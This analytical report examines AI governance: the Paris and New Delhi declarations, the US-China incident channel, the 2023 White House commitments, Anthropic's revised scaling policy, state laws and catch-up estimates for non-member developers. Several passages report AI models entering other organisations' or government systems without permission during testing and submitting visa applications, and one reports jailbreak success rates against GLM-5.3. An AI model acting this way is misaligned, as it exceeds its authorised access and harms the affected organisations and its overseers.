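### The Paris and New Delhi declarations

About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President J. D. Vance warned at the summit against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

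The Paris statement was nonbinding and required nothing of any company, yet the United States, which has the most frontier developers, refused to sign it, as did the United Kingdom. Low demands therefore do not guarantee participation. A government may refuse a harmless text because it dislikes the principle behind it or wants to send a message to voters and companies at home. The two governments' official reasons were also opposed, since the United States objected to regulation and the United Kingdom wanted a more substantial text.

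A year later, in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The text dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and with voluntary sharing of tools and knowledge, and it again required nothing of frontier developers. The United States rejoined the signatories without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit.

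### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Late on the last night, the White House published a list of results, including two on AI. The US and Chinese governments would hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. It reported no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

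The channel came together quickly. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that only the weekend before, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The dialogue was not entirely new, since both governments referred to its "next" exchange or round, and Xi spoke of continuing it in the Chinese account of the talks, covered in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

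The US and Chinese governments published different names for the dialogue. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both leaders had agreed on the term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence".

The larger gap is in the content. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. Officials may have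 settled some of this privately.

A recent case illustrates what is missing. In June 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing internal training and evaluation entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, nothing published about the channel would have required Washington to warn Beijing, or OpenAI to tell Washington. The Chinese government might have mistaken the intrusion for an American cyberattack if it had discovered it first. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of mistake because the two countries share no criteria for when to give notice or how to respond.

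Commentators have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That agreement did not limit any weapon either, but it specified the cable route, and each government promised to get messages promptly to its leader. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents has a vague threshold, but it lists what a government must report. The AI channel is undefined, but it could still be useful in a crisis, since a warning sent through it would be better than none.

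The governments could have sought a more ambitious agreement, because some of the industry was unusually open to restraint. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced slowdowns that month. But Trump and Xi rejected calls from the American technology sector to slow development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), and Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Analysts interviewed in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon for similar reasons. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also promoted AI as valuable for global competition.

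### Human involvement in military decisions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had negotiated the channel. On 10 November, before the next meeting, he said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

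Testing before release is the only item on the 2026 agenda that concerns frontier models themselves, but China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention it. Exchanging testing methods would also not require any company to use them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could obstruct even that.

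Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies, Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump then told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. They had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

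The next day Bessent gave a more definite account, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that the technology should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements.

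Bessent gave two versions of the commitment in the same interview. He said that humans have to be involved in "any" military decision, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a drone to choose by itself to attack a truck, as long as a person had launched the wider operation, but the first would not. Nobody has explained what makes an operation major.

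The word "involved" is just as vague. If software produces a list of 400 targets in an hour and an officer approves the whole list in five minutes, a human was involved, but few people would say the officer made 400 decisions.

It is also unclear how far China agrees with Bessent's account. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and for keeping the technology under human control. Its account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's general wording is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is not a promise about military operations, and neither side has a published text to hold the other to in a dispute.

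### Chip restrictions and the refusal of global rules

On Monday 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also covered chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

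The restrictions constrained AI companies more that week than anything Trump and Xi agreed. One government imposed them alone, mainly targeting the other country's developers. Bessent saw no contradiction, arguing that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that human involvement in military operations was unrelated to competition.

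He has a point, since rivals can agree on a rule without either losing an advantage, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963 when they set up the hotline. His argument would not apply to an agreement that slowed the training of more capable models, because that would affect the competition itself. This helps explain why governments have agreed on the military use of AI before agreeing on rules for what frontier developers do.

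On the same trip, Trump rejected broader rules, saying at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He accepted, though, that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. Xi's position is hard to test because he has not had to decide whether to accept foreign inspection of Chinese laboratories.

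Kratsios had set a limit on the bilateral talks as well. After the September summit he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Defenders of weak agreements usually hope for some such drift. Bessent sounded more open to it on 10 November, when he said that the need to manage new areas of risk would grow as AI advanced. An administration could hold both positions if it is willing to deal with Beijing directly but does not want an international body involved.

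The next test will be the G20, a group of major economies, whose leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's resort in Doral, near Miami, according to *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026). At a preparatory meeting in North Carolina in September, which Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were to attend, the American hosts planned to ask members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation against public trust and safety. The G20 cannot compel its members, and given the host's position, the summit text is unlikely to impose obligations on developers. Trump and Xi are also expected to meet there, for the fourth time in 2026, with tariffs and an expiring trade truce still unresolved between them.

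### What each agreement gave up

The times below are rough because summit declarations rarely have a formal start to their negotiations.

| Agreement | Time taken | United States and China | Binding? | What a frontier developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Under 5 months from the announcement of the summit | Both signed | No | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention, May 2024 | About 2 years of talks | United States signed; China took no part | Yes, once in force | Whatever its own government chooses to require |
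| Statement on nuclear decisions, November 2024 | 1 year from the agreement to hold talks | Both | No | Nothing |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 9 months after the Seoul summit | China only | No | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 1 year after the Paris summit | Both endorsed it | No | Nothing |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | About a week from the American proposal, after earlier talks | Both | No | Nothing |
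| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | 8 weeks after the September summit | Both, by Bessent's account | No | Nothing |

The most common concession is to make an agreement nonbinding, but nonbinding commitments can still be substantial. The withdrawals of nuclear weapons in autumn 1991 were nonbinding and covered thousands of warheads. The AI declarations are shallow because of their content, and a binding version of the Bletchley Declaration would have required almost as little.

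The sceptic's complaint that major powers are missing applies to Paris and the Council of Europe convention, but not to the understandings of 2026. Although these have only two parties, those two govern most of the world's frontier developers, so participation is high if measured by the share of frontier development covered rather than the number of states. This is the reverse of the Mine Ban Treaty, which was strict but lacked several major powers. The countries left out have no part in the channel but still have something to lose, as Australia found in June.

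The 2026 agreements required little, but it is unclear whether governments accepted weak terms in order to reach a deal quickly. Trump had publicly opposed new rules before both summits, and another year of talks with the same two leaders would probably not have produced limits on developers. The agreements seem closer to Fearon's account, in which governments quickly sign something vague because they see no way to enforce anything serious.

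The incident channel is a partial exception. Both governments say they want it, and deciding which events to report is largely a technical job. Officials could probably have drafted a threshold in a few months, but the state visit gave the governments a reason to announce the channel first. Haste may have weakened this agreement, as it weakened the reporting threshold in 1986, though the two governments can still add a threshold.

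Neither understanding beats Guest's four-year forecast, which was for restrictions on training AI models.

### Deeper obligations or wider wording

The strongest evidence that such agreements deepen over time comes from November 2024 to November 2026. The two governments began with a single decision, the use of nuclear weapons. They then created a dialogue and a channel, and moved on to major military operations in general. The commitment survived a change of US president, though many other American policies did not.

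The 2026 commitment is certainly broader than the 2024 one. If armies would otherwise let software launch conventional attacks, a rule against it could matter far more often than a rule about nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. But the standard may have weakened from human "control" to human involvement. The new commitment is also less well documented, because the leaders affirmed a specific sentence in 2024, while the evidence for the 2026 commitment is an American official's television interview.

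The new understanding probably does not require the United States or China to change what it does. A Pentagon directive from 2012 already called for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though it defined such weapons very narrowly. In the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, the United States was also in Geneva resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. If it had expected the new understanding to limit its forces, it would have had less reason to oppose a binding limit. The United States might reply that it was protecting itself against countries that would sign a treaty and then cheat.

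Leaders can repeat a principle for decades without adding to it. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev adopted that sentence in 1985, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022, as Croucher (2026) recounts in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen declaration also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

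The INF Treaty came two years after Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on the sentence, which is also somewhat encouraging, though Gorbachev might have made his concessions without it.

The September channel is the only substantive addition since 2024. It creates a procedure where none existed, and governments can attach duties to it later, though no such duties have been made public so far. The only other change has been broader wording. A published list of incidents that each government must report would be the first deeper commitment, and it would not require inspections or limits on any model.

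## Do voluntary commitments and national orders change what AI developers do?

The Montreal Protocol limited total CFC production in the United States but did not bind DuPont or any other chemical company, so the American government had to turn the national limit into rules for companies. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency divided the national total among the companies that had made or imported CFCs in 1986, in proportion to their shares that year. Once the limits took effect in 1989, a company that produced more than its allowance was breaking American law.

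An AI treaty would also bind states, so it would have to reach frontier developers through similar steps. A government that joined could pass a law, require a licence to export a model, write safety terms into its contracts with developers, or put pressure on them. Any of these steps can fail if the legislature refuses to ratify the treaty, officials leave gaps in the rules, or the regulator does not understand the models well enough to notice a breach.

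Governments can also deal with AI companies without a treaty, and they mostly have. They have usually asked developers for voluntary promises and occasionally given them orders.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House set up no system to check whether they did.

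In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and disagreed in about a quarter of cases, which the whole team then settled. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

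| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Share information about risks with other companies | 9 |
| Share information about risks with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

A company may have kept a promise without publishing any evidence, especially on security, where details could help a thief. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, though some of them must have had protections. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

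The study also measures whether companies kept their promises, which is different from whether the promises changed anything. As with treaties, a good record can mean that the signatories chose commitments that were easy to keep. Wang and colleagues point out that the market already gives companies a reason to report what their models can do, and OpenAI published a long report on the risks of GPT-4 four months before it made the commitments. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, perhaps because the first group's practices were closer to the commitments from the start.

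Sharing information with the government is a more convincing case of change. After the first commitments, the US government created the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it direct access to their models for testing. Those agreements required a government body able to run the tests.

### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 each promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. A company that kept this promise might have to abandon a model after spending billions of dollars on it.

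Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul text. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework by late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before the summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes these as an inspiration for the Seoul text. The summit therefore prompted at most nine of the 12 published frameworks.

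The frameworks are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. At least one company has already adopted each practice needed to close that gap, so the gap is better evidence of weakness than a low score against an ideal standard, which doesn't show much by itself.

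Stelling and colleagues found much of the wording in AI companies' safety frameworks too vague to predict a company's decisions or to check later whether it had kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework, even when the framework is clear. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

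### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable, which implied it would pause if they weren't ready. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

The main reason Anthropic gave in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

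Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of the new policy. Its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time they finished. No single company could implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation.

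Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had a reason not to conclude that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Downs and colleagues doubt that deep commitments last without enforcement. They would have expected Anthropic's promise to fail, because the company had no agreement with its competitors. The promise required little of the company while its models were far from the danger thresholds, and Anthropic withdrew it before having to pause.

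But the old policy was less strict than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The policy still changed what the company did. Anthropic credits it with the filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company developed them to meet its own standard and put them into use in May 2025, and the new policy keeps them.

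Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor that has one, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that it is safe and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither case applies if one close competitor is careless, and Anthropic thinks that situation is likely enough to plan for.

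Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some outsiders concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

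Anthropic can withdraw a promise without giving notice, whereas a government leaving the Mine Ban Treaty must give notice first. Anthropic's board can approve a new policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and the company can publish the policy on the day it takes effect. The changelog in a later edition lists four more revisions between April and July 2026.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

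On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a two-page accord. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

- controls on each model during training and deployment, covering its capabilities, its alignment and any unintended hacking
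- an internal team to check that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to do the same
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes what they find

The clause on hacking was clearly a response to earlier incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

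Trump's voluntary AI safety accord created no new legal requirements. It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

It had no deadlines either until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force, as reported in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

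The deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments because a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by a given day. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the minimum standards are internal, so a company could meet its deadline with weak standards. The auditors report to the board, so outsiders still won't be able to check compliance unless the companies also publish the results. Wang and colleagues identified this inability to check compliance as the main flaw of the 2023 commitments.

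The accord probably changes more for some companies than for others. Anthropic had already promised in February to commission a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. Nvidia scored 50% in the 2023 study and zero for protecting model weights, so it may have more to do.

In October the task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The accord's four layers do not include such reporting. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and this incident prompted the instruction, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

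### The withdrawal order of June 2026

The Trump administration had already shown that it could force a developer to act. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order did not create a licensing system. Just Security, an online legal journal, argued that such a system would need authority from an existing statute or a new law, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt to create one without it.

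On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 and its more powerful Mythos 5. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models, probably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. It restored them on 1 July.

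According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export law is a strained basis for the order. The Commerce Department had held that potential access alone does not count as releasing technology. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but Trump's own officials had rescinded it in 2025.

The order worked much faster than any of the voluntary commitments. Anthropic responded to it almost at once by taking two of its most valuable products off the market. Seventeen months after the first White House commitments, the average company could show that it had kept about half of them.

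But fast compliance is weak evidence of safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the decision was arbitrary, apparently prompted by Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards rather than by formal tests or an agreed threshold. Other developers could not have learned from the decision what to do differently. The order also restricted who could use the models, which would not stop a company from training a more capable one.

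It probably made other requests harder to refuse. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted users, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

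The companies that signed the accord in September had seen all this happen, so they may take its promises more seriously than the text alone gives them reason to. But the possibility of an order is a poor substitute for a stated penalty, because a company might receive an order despite keeping every promise, or never receive one despite breaking them.

### State laws

Several American states have turned parts of the companies' voluntary practice into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. It will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

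These laws fix two weaknesses of the Seoul commitments. Large developers must now publish a framework, even if they never made the commitments, and a state can penalise them for ignoring it.

Under SB 53, a developer still writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations, and uses the Responsible Scaling Policy for its wider plans. Other companies might do the same to keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that a state can enforce.

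### Whether soft promises prepare the ground for law

Anthropic says that frameworks like its own helped shape the laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund agree that the frameworks served as a foundation for those rules. Frameworks could have this effect because legislators can copy a practice that the leading companies already follow, and those companies can hardly argue that it is impossible.

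A legislature that copies existing practice will mostly require what companies already do. The state laws require companies to publish a framework, which 12 companies had already done voluntarily. California did not adopt the Seoul promise to stop developing a model whose risks a company cannot control. SB 53 can still change what lagging companies do, and it makes it harder for leading companies to quietly weaken their practices. But by the definition of depth used for treaties, it is fairly shallow for Anthropic or OpenAI.

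The opposing view is that promises delay law by letting governments and companies claim they have dealt with the problem. California offers some evidence. In the summer of 2024, soon after signing the Seoul commitments, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and SB 53 followed a year later. Signing in Seoul did not make these companies willing to accept similar duties in law. They would probably have opposed the bill even without the Seoul commitments, so the commitments may have made little difference to the veto.

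Federal policy fits the delay argument better. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulations covered the same issues. Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* records that when the Biden administration announced them, it said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden signed the order that October and Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments. Congress passed no general law on frontier safety.

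The 2026 accord includes the line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But on the day of the signing, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI and took place five weeks before the midterm elections. If the accord reassured voters, it may have reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate, much as the end of atmospheric nuclear testing reduced the pressure for a full test ban.

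The accord probably didn't displace a federal law, because Trump had resisted new safety rules before he signed it. The stronger objection is that it could give a later Congress or president an excuse not to act. That depends partly on what the companies publish. If they release the minimum standards due on 31 January, legislators can copy and improve them, as they did with the safety frameworks. If the standards go only to board committees, the accord will do much less to help legislators write a law.

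## What would a quick AI agreement need in order to constrain frontier developers?

No AI agreement so far has directly stopped a company from training or releasing a model. The older treaties suggest four questions to ask about any draft that is meant to do so:

- Does it require conduct that frontier developers would not choose anyway?
- Does it cover everyone who could reach the frontier while it is in force?
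- Can its members check whether the others are complying?
- Can they tighten the rules without negotiating a new treaty?

The Montreal Protocol did well on all four, although its first cuts were modest. The Biological Weapons Convention failed on checking.

The easiest way to tell whether a draft agreement would constrain frontier developers is to check which models released in the past year it would have stopped, delayed or changed. The Bletchley Declaration would not have had any of these effects on any of them.

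Tightening an agreement after it is signed matters more for AI than it did for missiles. The INF Treaty's 1987 wording still banned a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres thirty years later. A limit on computing power gets weaker with time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, if a treaty's limit on the size of training runs stayed fixed, a legal run three years later could produce a model that would have needed 27 times the limit when the treaty was signed.

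### How soon a holdout would catch up

If every developer covered by the agreement stopped improving its models today, a developer outside it that is *L* months behind and keeps improving at its current pace would catch up in *L* months and then take the lead.

The best recent estimates of *L* come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with the best publicly available closed models on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed American model had reached 93 days earlier. If American developers had stopped that day, Kimi's developer would have caught up around 6 March 2027.

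American companies can also be holdouts. Amazon did not sign the September accord with the White House, and its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

The lag is longer for some abilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reached that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found two earlier Chinese models to be four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Across abilities in general, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

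These figures could be too low. Raschka notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary use.

The assumption that the outsider keeps its pace is less reliable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways for a developer with little computing power to compete: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the output of their models. The last two mainly help it catch up. An outsider that relied on them would probably slow down once it had nobody left to copy, so *L* is a better guide to when it would catch up than to how fast it would progress afterward. The outsider might instead speed up if researchers left the frozen companies to join it.

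Something close to this has already happened with cyberattacks. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and gave access only to a limited group. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and that anyone could download it. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time.

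They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but others have found much the same abilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

Anthropic's restraint was still useful because trusted defenders used Mythos Preview during the delay to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A delay of a few months can help if somebody has a use for the time, but it would help much less if the goal were to solve a research problem that might take ten years.

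### What limits on chips would change

If the outsider slows to a fraction *r* of its former pace, it needs *L* ÷ *r* months to catch up. At half pace, Kimi's three-month gap would take six months to close.

Two growth rates that Scher and colleagues cite give a rough value of *r* for chip limits. The computation used to train frontier models has grown by four to five times a year, and better methods have made each unit of computation about three times as effective each year. Together they multiply a developer's effective computing power by 12 to 15 each year. If chip limits stopped an outsider's training runs from growing, only the threefold yearly gain from better methods would remain. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 42% of the former pace. A three-month lag would then last about seven months, and a seven-month lag about 17.

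The true delay could be longer, because developers need chips for experiments as well as final training runs, so their methods would improve more slowly too. It could also be much shorter if someone invents a much better method. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress in methods.

Existing controls fall well short of freezing anyone's computing power, since Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or buy domestic ones. Epoch AI estimated in April that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Yet the lag in cyber abilities that AISI measured shrank while the controls were in place, though it might have shrunk further without them.

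An agreement does not have to stop its members completely. If members continue at a fraction *s* of their former pace, and an outsider *L* months behind moves at a fraction *r* of that same pace, the outsider catches up after *L* ÷ (*r* − *s*) months. Suppose the outsider starts three months behind, members slow to 25% of their former pace, and chip limits hold the outsider to 42%. The outsider then needs about a year and a half to catch up. With a full stop and no chip limits, it would need three months. Governments that want a lasting lead over holdouts should therefore care at least as much about the outsider's chips as about how strictly they restrain their own companies.

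There are limits to this. To stretch a seven-month lag to ten years, governments would have to cut the outsider's pace by about 94%.

### Without China, with China, or with everyone

| Who stops | Nearest outsider | Delay if it keeps its pace | Delay if its training runs stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and its allies | Chinese developers | 3–7 months | 7–17 months |
| The United States and China | A developer in another country | About 2 years | Nearly 5 years |
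| Nearly every country | A secret project | Unknown | Unknown |

An agreement without China would gain little time, and chip limits would be hard to maintain because China makes its own chips. Such an agreement could still be worthwhile if it required something other than a halt. Requiring American developers to report incidents or protect their model weights would do some good even if Chinese developers didn't follow the same rule, just as the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests did some good although France and China did not join.

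Scher and colleagues offer the two-year figure for an agreement between the United States and China as a likely estimate. It may be too high, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is already public. A developer in a third country could download it and begin three months behind, although improving it would take chips and skilled staff. Some chips are available outside the two countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The remaining 18% or so is more than China's share, but it is spread over many countries, and American companies operate some of it.

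The United States and China could control access to those chips more effectively together than either can alone. If both restricted sales to countries that allowed prohibited training, those countries would have few other suppliers. This would resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade limits.

A wide agreement closes most of the gaps left by non-members but gives more governments a chance to weaken it. In September 2026, the G20 adopted a framework at a meeting in North Carolina, backed by every member, including China and Russia, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) opens by presenting AI as a source of productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. This fits Underdal's law, which holds that an agreement is limited to what its least ambitious party will accept, in this case the American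 hosts.

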